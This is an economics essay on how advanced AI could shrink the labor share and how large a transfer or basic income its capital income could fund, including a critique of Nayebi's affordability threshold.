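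Hémous and Olsen fitted an extended version of their model to American data from 1963 to 2012. Over that period the pay advantage of skilled workers rose by 33 percent, and the labor share has fallen by 7 percentage points since the 1970s. The model follows these trends fairly closely, along with the weak growth in labor productivity that puzzled economists who expected automation to raise it. Productivity grows slowly in the model because research into automation crowds out research into new products. The fit is evidence that the mechanism is large enough to matter, but weaker evidence that it caused the trends, since they chose the parameters to match the same data.

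The labor share cannot reach zero in this model because high-skill production workers always receive a fixed fraction of output. That assumption was reasonable for industrial robots and earlier computers, but not for an AI system that can do legal or scientific work.

The tax base available to a government depends on who receives the income that workers lose. In the simplest version of the model, machines are an intermediate good, so their cost drops out of GDP and all income other than wages is monopoly profit. Any fall in the labor share therefore raises the profit share by the same amount. These profits last because product rights never expire and, unlike in the Aghion–Howitt model, no new firm takes the profits away. In the version fitted to the data, machines are capital, and part of the income goes to their owners as an ordinary return. The same fall in the labor share can thus produce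 a tax base that is mostly profit or one that is mostly the return on equipment.

### When machines can do every essential task

In the models so far, when workers keep a lasting share of income, it is because machines cannot do some of their work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what happens when machines can do all of it. They take up Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich accumulate capital faster than everyone else. Accumulation raises the capital share only if σ is above 1, and they think Piketty was wrong to assume that σ was above 1 in the past.

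There is strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this to be true at least in the United States. Among countries with the most advanced technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors also mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor limits output. If robots could each do a worker's job, an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent more efficient as from making the workers 1 percent more efficient.

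They argue that advanced AI and robotics would change this. In the formula of Aghion and colleagues, too, labor receives nothing once every task is automated (β = 1). People might still work alongside machines, however. Suppose 1,000 workers share an economy with robots that can do everything a worker does, and each worker earns the same as each robot. Labor's share of income is then 50 percent with 1,000 robots, 10 percent with 9,000, and 1 percent with 99,000. This share can shrink without wages falling.

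The essay drew several replies. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated. The economist Brian Albrecht tried to state them in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may raise the capital share but argues that the share could settle at 50 to 80 percent. He thinks it would reach 100 percent only if labor and capital are perfect substitutes, which would make labor worthless, or if capital accumulates forever.

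The robot example shows that perfect substitutes do not make labor worthless, since every worker still earns what a robot earns. The labor share falls because the number of robots grows. Both of Albrecht's routes therefore depend on whether investors keep adding machines, and his argument about that is the more important one.

Investors add machines as long as the return covers depreciation plus the return savers require. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly through obsolescence, and that savers require about 3 percent, so a machine would have to return 33 percent a year. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is 2 and another dollar of machinery always adds at least 20 cents a year to output. With a required return of 33 percent, accumulation stops when the capital share reaches 61 percent. With ordinary equipment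 that loses 5 percent a year, the required return is only 8 percent, which machines always exceed, so accumulation never stops.

Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than this calculation suggests, because it can delay the rise in the capital share but cannot cap it permanently. A machine loses 25 percent of its value to obsolescence because next year an investor can buy the same capacity for 25 percent less. A dollar invested this year adds 20 cents, but a dollar invested next year adds 27 cents, and one invested the year after adds 36 cents, which is above the hurdle. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the hurdle falls back to about 8 percent.

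Albrecht also notes that shortages of land, energy or materials could stop accumulation more permanently. But the income would then go to whoever owns the scarce resource. Trammell and Patel put the natural resource share of world income at around 5 percent and expect it to stay low for a long time. If it did rise, workers would gain only if they owned land or mines.

Albrecht's argument about the transition is stronger. An economy could spend decades with a capital share between 40 and 80 percent, and wages would still be a large source of income and tax revenue during that time. A government that plans only for the endpoint would budget for the wrong conditions in most years.

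### Work that people want from people

Labor might also stay valuable because some customers want a human being to do the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up by Trammell, starts with a simple example in which this keeps the labor share high. Consumers value machine-made goods up to a maximum of 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods up to a maximum of 1. Each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. With one unit of human-made goods per person, the share of spending that goes to labor depends on how many machine-made goods there are:

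| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending that goes to labor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In this example, people care far less about human-made goods than about other goods, but they run out of uses for the other goods. Most growth models rule this out by treating all consumption as a single good whose composition does not change as people get richer.

Trammell still expects the labor share to approach zero. Other things besides human attention will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, and people could spend their money on those instead. In contests such as war, lawsuits and advertising, each side wants more than its rival has, so spending may not fall when the equipment becomes cheap. Human services also take up the customer's time, so people may turn them down even when they are free. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take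 a free one with a driver, and people might skip concerts if machines could provide a good enough evening.

These are conjectures about tastes under conditions no one has observed. Current data offer little support for a large human-service economy, though they don't rule one out. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

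Trammell also distinguishes the labor share from wages. He writes that in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything because people still gain from trading with machine owners, but he thinks wages could fall to zero. If a few star performers earned most of the remaining labor income, the labor share could stay well above zero while ordinary workers earned a tiny fraction of GDP. The labor share alone would then be a poor guide to how large a transfer most households would need.

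### Income to hardware, not software

When labor's share of income shrinks, the lost share could go to the companies that make AI software or to the owners of the machines that run it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect it to go to the machines' owners. Their paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, is mainly a survey of policies but begins with a model of production.

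Output in the model requires physical action and instructions. Capital, including computer chips and robots, performs the action. People and AI software provide the instructions. The two inputs are complements, since instructions accomplish nothing without a machine or a body to carry them out. The outcome then depends on how well software can replace human thinking:

- If AI remains a tool that people use, human thinking is the scarce kind of instruction. The share of income going to AI software rises for a while and then falls to zero, which leaves income divided between people and capital.
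- If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, output grows much more during the transition, but the shares end up in the same place.
- If AI can do every essential task, human thinking is no longer scarce. Labor's share goes to zero, and so does the share of AI software, while the share of physical capital goes to 100 percent.

Software loses its share in the last case because it can run on all the suitable hardware available. Suppose σ between hardware and software is 0.5 and both matter equally. The ratio of hardware income to software income then equals the ratio of software to hardware. If there is ten times as much software as hardware, hardware receives 91 percent of income, and if there is a hundred times as much, 99 percent. Growiec and colleagues add that the software share might rise sharply for a time before it falls, especially if AI can quickly operate machines built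 for people.

This result conflicts with the common view that AI developers will end up with most of the world's income. It assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, and the model does not specify how much market power companies have. A company that alone owned the best software could charge chip owners much more than the software's contribution, and the extra would be an innovation rent in the Aghion–Howitt sense. Whether AI income takes the form of rents on software or returns on chips therefore depends on competition between AI companies. A tax office can also find chips more easily than it can determine the value of a program.

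### The labor share in 2026

The American labor share is at a record low, but the evidence that AI lowered it is weak. The nonfarm business labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to revised Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, 0.1 percentage points below the record low set the previous quarter. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation.

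Part of the recent fall in labor's share comes from tariffs. The value of business output includes customs duties and other taxes on production, which go to the government and so are neither wages nor capital income. If workers receive 60 percent of what remains after these taxes, a rise in the taxes from 8 to 9 percent of output lowers labor's share from 55.2 to 54.6 percent, even without any automation. These taxes also lower the Commerce Department measure of 49.6 percent that Main Street Independent reported, since gross domestic income includes them.

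In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken excludes taxes from the calculation and finds no decline in the labor share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The share had already fallen from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, and Prakken thinks early software that could act on people's behalf is a plausible cause.

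The task models don't support Prakken's claim that a falling labor share is the surefire marker that firms have adopted AI agents (AI systems that carry out work by themselves). Automation pushes the labor share down, but with σ below 1, heavy investment in data centers pushes it up by raising capital per worker, and the two effects can cancel out for years. A flat share could mean that AI has automated very little so far, or that it has automated a good deal while capital grew quickly. Telling these cases apart would take data on which tasks firms have handed to machines.

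There is some evidence of an effect in Europe. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues, which found that AI development lowers the labor share across European regions. Comparing regions can detect an effect that is not visible in national totals, but it does not show how much those totals have changed, because workers or sales may have moved between regions.

The unadjusted labor share is still the right one for the affordability formula, because a wage tax raises less relative to GDP when wages are a smaller part of it, whatever the reason. But when tariffs cause the fall in the labor share, the government already has the money, so also counting it as capital income that could pay for a transfer would overstate what is available.

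## How large a transfer would keep workers whole

The size of the transfer depends as much on its aim as on the fall in the labor share. In the invented country of 1,000 people, AI doubled GDP to $200 million and cut the labor share from 60 to 40 percent, so total wages rose from $60 million to $80 million. If the aim is for workers as a group to earn at least what they would have earned without AI, and wages would otherwise have stayed at $60 million, no transfer is needed. Keeping their share of GDP at 60 percent would take a transfer of $40 million, or 20 percent of GDP. A basic income of $12,000 for every resident would cost $12 million, or 6 percent of GDP.

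### Keeping total labor income on its path

Real economies also grow without AI, so a comparison with today's wages is not enough. Let s₀ be the labor share and g₀ the yearly growth rate without AI, and let s₁ and g₁ be the same quantities with AI. If GDP is now Y, then after t years workers would have earned s₀Y(1+g₀)^t without AI, and they earn s₁Y(1+g₁)^t with it. The transfer has to cover the difference. Dividing by GDP with AI gives its share of the economy:

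b = s₀ × ((1+g₀)/(1+g₁))^t − s₁

If the result is negative, total labor income is already above its old path and no transfer is needed. Keeping labor's share of GDP constant requires a transfer equal to s₀ − s₁ of GDP, however fast the economy grows.

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how far labor's share of income can fall over ten years before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. He assumes 2 percent growth and a 60 percent labor share without AI. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, GDP ends up 34 percent larger than it would have been, and labor's share can fall to about 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, GDP ends up more than twice as large, and the share can fall to about 28 percent. The formula reproduces both labor shares.

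He then compares three views of AI. The pessimist, following Acemoglu, expects AI to displace some work without raising productivity much. The optimist expects new tasks and work that AI complements. The techno-optimist, following Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expects AI to displace three-quarters of labor income and growth to reach 10 percent.

| View | Growth with AI | Labor share after ten years | Transfer to keep total labor income on its path, % of GDP | Transfer to keep labor's share at 60%, % of GDP |
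|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | none | 8.6 |
| Techno-optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3 | 37.1 |

The fourth column shows Tabarrok's own results. Putting his rounded inputs into the formula gives 2.8 for the pessimist, which differs from his result because of rounding. The last column is 60 minus the labor share.

Compensating workers takes a transfer twice as large in the techno-optimist's economy as in the pessimist's, but the larger transfer is much easier to pay. It would take about 9 percent of the extra income that AI brings to owners of capital, compared with more than two-thirds in the pessimist's economy. Tabarrok concludes that redistribution is hard when AI cuts the labor share without much growth, and manageable when growth is fast.

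His figures describe only the tenth year, and the transfer needed in each year depends on when growth rises and when the labor share falls. If growth is 10 percent from the start and the labor share falls steadily from 60 to 22.9 percent over ten years, workers as a group need no transfer until the sixth year. If the share falls to 22.9 percent within five years instead, the transfer in the fifth year is 18 percent of GDP, because the economy has not yet grown enough to make up for the loss. The formula also implies that the transfer is temporary if growth continues. If the share stays at 22.9 percent, total labor income is back on its old path by the thirteenth year.

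The starting labor share of 60 percent is higher than the official 52.8 percent for nonfarm businesses. Starting from 52.8 percent and cutting the share in the same proportion lowers the techno-optimist's transfer from 5.3 to 4.7 percent of GDP, since workers have less to lose. The no-AI path is also uncertain, because the labor share was already falling before AI. Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon told Fortune (2026) that the share could fall even below 50 percent. If the share would have dropped anyway, a transfer that restores workers' income to 60 percent of the no-AI GDP compensates them for more than they lost to AI.

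### Losses inside a stable total

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a case in which the total hardly changes but a large group loses a great deal. They work at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their task model has two groups of workers. AI can take over tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) but does not directly affect other workers, such as electricians.

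In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 percent above its no-AI path and the labor share is 45 percent. Total labor income is then about 60 percent of no-AI GDP (0.45 × 1.32), almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so Tabarrok's formula gives a transfer of zero. But cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less per job than they would have without AI, and nearly 18 percent of them are unemployed. Their combined wages are 31 percent below the no-AI path, while workers in other occupations earn 34 percent more per job than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

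The stable total for labor income depends on an uncertain assumption about how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. In the main version, a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. When Korinek and colleagues cut that response to 1 percent, GDP is only 21 percent above its path and the labor share falls to 41 percent. The formula then gives a transfer of about 8 percent of GDP just to restore total labor income. If capital is available without limit at its old return, labor income ends up well above its path and no transfer is needed to restore it.

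In another scenario, AI takes over many tasks but does them only somewhat better than people did, and displaced workers are slow to find new jobs. GDP rises by 7 percent, and restoring cognitive workers' income takes 84 percent of that gain. The transfer, a little under 6 percent of GDP, is smaller than in the extreme scenario, but it leaves only 16 percent of the gain for everyone else.

Tabarrok (2026) responded in a second post, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. He ran the model's code for ten years and found that workers as a group need a transfer only in the modest scenario, where growth is slow. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, which could change the result for the occupations that gain in their model. The ten-year run therefore extends into the years for which they trust the model least.

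He also thinks the 9 percent makes the problem look harder than it is, partly because occupations can shrink as workers retire and fewer young people enter. A retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing from the start. This helps the totals recover, but there is evidence that it does little for the people who lose their jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review research on earlier displacements. Ten years after American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Places that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their employment, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs.

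Tabarrok's other main suggestion is to compensate workers by shifting taxes from wages to consumption, so that owners of capital pay part of them. When labor receives 45 percent of GDP and accounts for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar shifted saves workers 55 cents. A shift worth 5 percent of GDP would give them 2.75 percent of GDP without raising total revenue. Workers gain less if owners of capital save a larger share of their income than workers do. If workers account for 60 percent of consumption, for example, they gain only 40 cents on the dollar, or 2 percent of GDP.

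Payroll taxes also shrink as a share of GDP when wages do. Tabarrok puts federal payroll taxes at about 6 percent of GDP, which is a tenth of wages when labor's share is 60 percent. In the techno-optimist's economy, the same tax rate would raise only 2.3 percent of GDP. Replacing the payroll tax with a consumption tax would save workers about 1.8 percent of GDP, a third of the 5.3 percent they need. This change can help a good deal in a moderate scenario, but in the scenario with the largest fall in the labor share it is not enough unless the government also cuts income taxes on wages.

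Tabarrok cites two cases as evidence that governments can pay compensation on a large scale. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's one-time payment to slaveowners after abolition was roughly 5 percent. Both are far below 9 percent every year, but they show that a legislature can act quickly or pay a large sum once. An economy that is a third richer would also have more to pay with.

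### Workers who compete with AI and workers who build it

Matthew Jackson of Stanford and Zafer Kanik of Glasgow work out which workers lose and what tax would protect them. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume that people make AI, whereas most task models treat machines as capital. They divide workers by their role:

- Substitutable workers, such as customer service agents and routine coders, do work that AI can also do.
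- Complementary workers, such as software architects and machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere.
- Final-goods workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

In the simplest version, only complementary workers build AI, and each makes A units, where A is AI productivity. One unit of AI does the work of one substitutable worker, so employers will not pay that worker more than the price of a unit. As AI gets cheaper, the substitutable wage falls. Because AI producers compete, each builder earns A times the price of a unit, and other employers have to match this pay to keep complementary workers. The complementary wage is therefore always A times the substitutable wage.

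If the three groups are the same size and equally important in production, the equations give the following wages, with each group's wage at the start of AI adoption set to 100:

| AI productivity (A) | Substitutable workers | Final-goods workers | Complementary workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 69 | 104 | 139 | 104 |
| 4 | 46 | 116 | 186 | 116 |
| 9 | 28 | 141 | 253 | 141 |

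Final-goods workers' wages rise exactly in line with GDP because of the model's particular production function. Substitutable workers lose more than half their wage by the time GDP has grown 16 percent. They stay employed in the model because their wage falls until employers hire all of them.

Retraining does not narrow the gap between the two wages unless it is extensive enough to push the economy out of the transition. If some substitutable workers become engineers, engineers' wages fall, but AI also gets cheaper, and the ratio of the two wages stays at A. Retraining still helps the people who switch, and it lowers the tax needed to protect the rest, because fewer people need support and more people pay the tax.

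### Two targets and two tax paths

For the tax analysis, Jackson and Kanik leave out final-goods workers, who gain anyway, and tax complementary workers to pay substitutable ones. A government could aim to keep substitutable workers' consumption at its level before the advance in AI. It could also aim to share the gains in proportion, so that both groups' incomes grow at the same rate. With two groups of equal size and importance, the required tax rates on complementary wages are:

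| AI productivity (A) | Substitutable wage before transfer | Complementary wage before tax | Tax rate to protect consumption | Tax rate to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% |

The tax rate needed to protect consumption rises at first because the loss grows proportionally faster than the tax base. It later falls because a worker who earned 100 cannot lose more than 100, while the tax base keeps growing. At A = 4, the loss is 50 and complementary workers earn 200, so a 25 percent tax covers it. At A = 16, the loss is 75 and complementary workers earn 400, so about 19 percent is enough.

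Sharing gains equally requires a tax rate that rises as the economy grows, because the income that substitutable workers must reach grows too. Complementary workers earn 4 times as much as substitutable workers at A = 4 and 16 times as much at A = 16, and the tax has to close the whole gap. In this example the rate approaches 50 percent as A rises, with complementary workers earning nearly all income and transferring about half of it to substitutable workers.

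The tax rate needed to keep workers whole does not always peak during the transition. If substitutable workers also help to build AI and receive half of the wages paid in that sector, AI displaces the last of them from final production before the rate peaks. In that case, the rate rises throughout the transition and starts to fall only afterwards, when all wages grow with GDP again.

All income in this model goes to workers, so the labor share is always 100 percent and total labor income rises whenever GDP does. Tabarrok's formula would therefore give a transfer of zero in every row of the table, but protecting substitutable workers at A = 4 takes 20 percent of GDP. Equal weights make the example extreme, since half of all workers compete directly with AI, but the formula would also fail to cover the losses of a smaller group.

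Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so even a 50 percent rate does not reduce output. If engineers worked less or moved abroad, there would be less to share, and the government would have to raise the rate further. The tax office would also have trouble identifying whom to tax, because it can see that a person has a high income but not whether it came from building AI or running a hospital. Jackson and Kanik add that the gains may go to owners of chips, energy or data as well as to engineers, and that a tax should reach those incomes too. A monopoly in AI would shift part of the gains to profits and change which tax could pay for the transfer.

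### The price of a basic income

Compensating workers for what they would have earned gets harder to justify as wages shrink, because fewer people have a wage history on which to base a payment. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to gradually stop being the main way of distributing income if the labor share collapses, and argue that countries will need other ways. The best-known candidate is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

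The United States had roughly 265 million adults in 2024 and a GDP of about $29 trillion. Paying each adult $12,000 a year, below the single-person poverty line of about $15,000, would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 11 percent of GDP. Paying $15,000 to every resident, including children, would cost $5.1 trillion, or about 17 percent. Whether AI income could pay for the smaller transfer depends on how large that income becomes and how much of it the government can collect.

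A fixed payment takes a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows, as it did in the invented country. If the payment stays at $12,000 in today's prices, after ten years it would cost 9 percent of GDP with 2 percent annual growth per person, 7 percent with 5 percent growth, and 4 percent with 10 percent growth. But the payment would also shrink relative to what other people have, from about 14 percent of GDP per person today to about 5 percent after ten years of 10 percent growth.

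The gross cost of a basic income overstates how much money moves between people, because many recipients also pay the taxes that fund it. *The Cost of Basic Income* (2024) gives an example with three citizens who each receive $2. Two of them are well off and pay the $6 in tax, so they get $4 back and the other $2 goes to the third citizen. The net cost is $2, a third of the gross cost. If the poorer citizen pays $1 of the tax, the net cost falls to $1, a sixth of the gross cost.

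A 20 percent income tax would leave someone who earns $60,000 no better or worse off, since the tax equals the $12,000 payment. Someone who earns $30,000 would gain $6,000, and someone who earns $120,000 would lose $12,000. Net cost is the better measure of redistribution, but the affordability formula has to use the gross cost, because the government must collect all the money before paying it out and the 20 percent rate applies to each extra dollar people earn.

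Food stamps, the earned income tax credit and Supplemental Security Income together cost roughly $225 billion a year, less than 1 percent of GDP, so replacing all three with a UBI would lower its net cost only from 11 percent of GDP to a little over 10. Ending Social Security and Medicare would save much more, about 9 percent of GDP combined, but the average retired worker receives about $24,000 a year from Social Security alone. A $12,000 UBI would replace only half of that, and retirees would also lose their health insurance.

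Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, compared UBI designs with existing American programs and found that a UBI would direct a much larger share of transfers to households without children, elderly members or disabled members, and more to middle-income households relative to poor ones. They write that a UBI large enough to raise transfers to low-income families would be "enormously expensive". Pacific Standard's *A Universal Basic Income Might Hurt Poor People More Than Help*, a press account of their work, adds that low-income families could end up worse off than they are now.

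Suppose a single mother receives $15,000 a year from food assistance, tax credits and disability benefits. If a $12,000 payment replaced them, she would lose $3,000, while a childless worker who had received no benefits would gain $12,000. Adding the payment to her existing benefits would avoid the loss, but then there would be no savings to subtract from the 11 percent.

A payment of $12,000 to every adult would not keep displaced professionals whole, because an office worker who loses an $80,000 job would get back only 15 percent of that salary. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the payment would cost about 8 percent of the larger GDP, nearly as much as the 9 percent that would fully restore cognitive workers' income. Much of the money would go to retirees and to workers whose wages AI had raised by a third.

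## When AI capital income could pay for a universal transfer

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi 2025) adds a measure of AI capability to a task model and solves for the level at which the government's share of AI capital income would pay for a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of giving every American adult $12,000 a year. The 2026 revision puts that level at roughly five to seven times the productivity of automation before AI. If the government collected a third of the income instead of about a seventh, 3.2 times would be enough.

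The US threshold is not credible because it would require capital owners to receive more than all of GDP. The budget condition behind it is sound, however, and it sets an upper limit on what a tax on capital income can fund.

### The model

Output in the model requires many tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them, people do the rest, and σ is below 1, so scarce tasks hold output back. GDP is

Y = A × [(zβ)^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

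where K is capital, L is labor, A is the general level of technology and z is AI capability. When z is 1, machines are as productive as they were before AI, and the formula is the same as in the task models of Aghion and colleagues. Nayebi keeps β fixed and allows no new tasks for people. He calls this a conservative stress test.

Capital earns what its last unit adds to output, which gives

capital share = (zβ)^(1−ρ) × (A × K/Y)^ρ

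Part of this income goes on running the AI systems: computing, energy, safety work and compliance. Nayebi calls that fraction c. The government obtains a fraction Θ of the remainder through taxes, ownership or fees, so it can afford the transfer when

b ≤ Θ(1−c) × capital share

This is the affordability formula with capital income as the only tax base and no existing commitments. Proposition 1 of the paper solves it for z:

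z* = [b / (Θ(1−c) × β^(1−ρ) × (A × K/Y)^ρ)]^σ

Nayebi also needs a value for K/Y, the capital stock divided by annual output. He assumes people save a constant fraction of output, so K/Y settles at the saving rate divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates.

### The American threshold

| Input | Value | Where Nayebi gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer share (b) | 0.11 | $12,000 a year for each adult |
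| Public capture rate (Θ) | 0.145 | Midpoint of a 13–16% effective corporate tax rate |
| Operating-cost share (c) | 0.60 | An estimate that OpenAI's gross margin is about 40% |
| Automated share (β) | 0.42 | A 2023 survey's forecast for business tasks in 2027 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.66 | Midpoint of American estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Capital divided by output (K/Y) | 3.28 | 22% saving, 1.1% growth, 5.6% depreciation |

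With these numbers, Θ(1−c) is 0.145 × 0.40 = 0.058, so the government collects 5.8 cents of each dollar of capital income. Dividing 0.11 by 0.058 gives 1.90. If A is 1, the capital share before AI is 0.42^1.515 × 3.28^−0.515, or 0.146. The ratio of 1.90 to 0.146 is 13, and 13^0.66 is 5.4. Raising Θ to 0.33 lowers this result to 3.2.

Nayebi reports 5.6 and 3.2. The American figure differs slightly because of A, which he takes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics productivity index that stood at 106.8 in 2024. The index is 100 in 2017 only because the Bureau chose that year as its base. If it had chosen a year when productivity was half as high, A would be twice as large and the threshold would be 7.1 with no change in the economy, so the exact multiple doesn't mean much.

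The threshold also depends on the other inputs. Nayebi finds that it is about 5 if operating costs take half of AI income and about 8 if they take three-quarters. With one-third capture, these fall to about 3 and 5. A smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP lowers the threshold to 3.3 at today's capture and to 1.9 at one-third. Putting the lowest and highest estimates of σ into the formula gives 6.4 and 4.9, respectively.

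In an earlier version of the paper, AI capability would cross the threshold around 2028 if it doubled every year, around 2031 if it doubled every two years, in 2038 if every five, and in 2052 if every ten. In the 2026 version, Nayebi writes that the exercise is not a forecast of AI timelines.

### A capital share of 190 percent

The 1.90 in the calculation is the capital share that the transfer requires, or 190 percent of GDP. Capital income is part of GDP, so its share cannot exceed 100 percent at any level of AI capability. The formula still gives an answer because it does not cap the capital share. With the American inputs, the formula's share exceeds 100 percent once z is above about 3.6.

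The error comes from holding K/Y at 3.28 while z rises. When z is 5.6, the production function requires capital to be at least 11 times annual output, however many people work. Saving 22 percent of output would then replace at most about 2 percent of the capital stock each year, while 5.6 percent wears out.

The paper's technical appendix does not resolve this. The proof of Proposition 1 shows that the capital share rises with z, then solves for the z that balances the budget without checking that the share stays below 100 percent. A later part of the appendix, on how people choose their saving, uses the rule that the last unit of capital adds no more to output than the average unit does. This rule implies that capital income cannot exceed GDP, but Nayebi does not apply it to the threshold. The earlier version has no cap either, so on the dates it gives, z would reach a level at which the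 budget still would not balance.

Replacing the impossible share with 100 percent gives the largest transfer that capital income could fund:

b ≤ Θ(1−c)

At today's US capture rate and Nayebi's cost share, this ceiling is 5.8 percent of GDP, about half the cost of the $12,000 payment. It holds for any production function and any level of AI capability, because it relies only on the fact that capital owners cannot receive more than all of the economy's income.

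Nayebi also compares countries, using statutory tax rates as scenarios, not as estimates of what each government collects. The table applies his formula, with all the other American inputs unchanged, to five countries' statutory corporate tax rates (Japan's is approximate) and to the American effective rate:

| | Rate | Threshold (z*) | Capital share required | Ceiling, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
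| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 7.7 | 306% | 3.6 |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% | 5.8 |
| Singapore | 17% | 5.0 | 162% | 6.8 |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 | 133% | 8.2 |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 | 125% | 8.8 |
| Japan | 30% | 3.5 | 92% | 12.0 |

Only Japan's rate leaves an 11 percent transfer below the ceiling. The comparison is unfair to the United States because only its rate accounts for deductions and credits. At the federal statutory rate of 21 percent, the American threshold would be 4.4, the same as Sweden's. The table also omits income from government investments, which matters most in Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where state funds have large holdings.

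The cost share c, set at 60 percent, is the least reliable of the American inputs, and lowering it raises the ceiling. Much of what an AI company spends on computing becomes capital income for the companies that own the chips and data centers, and the government can tax that income too. A large part of the 60 percent therefore belongs in the economy-wide tax base.

A more defensible deduction is depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out capital, which is about 18 percent of GDP with Nayebi's inputs. If the government took 14.5 percent of all capital income after depreciation, which is today's capture rate, it could raise at most 11.8 percent of GDP. That would cover the $12,000 payment only once owners of capital received 94 percent of GDP.

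### Better machines on the same tasks

With one-third capture, the required capital share is 83 percent, which is high but possible. The problem in this case is that AI capability, as Nayebi models it, lowers output.

Replacing β with zβ spreads the same capital over z times as many tasks, while the number of tasks people do stays the same. Raising z therefore works like adding tasks that machines must do to finish a product. Since σ is below 1, other tasks cannot easily substitute for them, and output falls.

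Nayebi considered the more usual approach, which is to multiply capital by z, so that a machine twice as good counts as two machines. He rejected it because it would make AI look less important when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In fact the effect on the capital share would reverse. The table compares the two approaches, using the American inputs with A at 1 and keeping capital and labor fixed:

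| AI capability (z) | Output, Nayebi's formula | Capital share, Nayebi's formula | Output, better machines | Capital share, better machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15% | 100 | 15% |
| 2 | 63 | 33% | 109 | 11% |
| 3.2 | 36 | 50% | 114 | 9% |
| 5.6 | 13 | 70% | 119 | 7% |

When machines improve at the tasks they already do, the economy grows but capital's share of income falls, which is the Baumol effect again. Under this approach, therefore, no level of z is high enough to fund the transfer.

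In Nayebi's formula, capital income becomes a larger share of a much smaller GDP. The table keeps the capital stock fixed, but a poorer economy saves less, so its capital shrinks over time. At the one-third-capture threshold, output settles at about 4 percent of its starting level once capital has adjusted. The government can collect 11 percent of GDP at that point, but that would equal about half a percent of the country's GDP before AI.

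The same problem follows from Nayebi's condition that, if capability keeps growing, capital must grow even faster for output to stay on its normal path. With σ at 0.66, each doubling of z requires 7.7 times as much capital to produce the same output. Capital growing this fast would soon be many times larger than 3.28 years of output, the ratio the threshold depends on.

### More automated tasks

Automating more tasks raises the capital share without making the country poorer. The next table keeps z at 1 and raises β instead. Each row describes the economy after capital has adjusted to 3.28 times output, and revenue is 5.8 percent of capital income, as in Nayebi's US case.

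| Automated share (β) | Output per worker | Capital share | Revenue, % of GDP | Cost of a fixed $12,000, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 100 | 15% | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 232 | 25% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.7 | 452 | 32% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 1,204 | 39% | 2.2 | 0.9 |

By the time machines do 80 percent of tasks, even today's low rate of capture raises more than twice the revenue needed to pay every adult $12,000, because output has grown twelvefold and the payment has become small relative to the economy. That revenue is only 2.2 percent of GDP, so it would cover just a fifth of a transfer that stayed at 11 percent of GDP.

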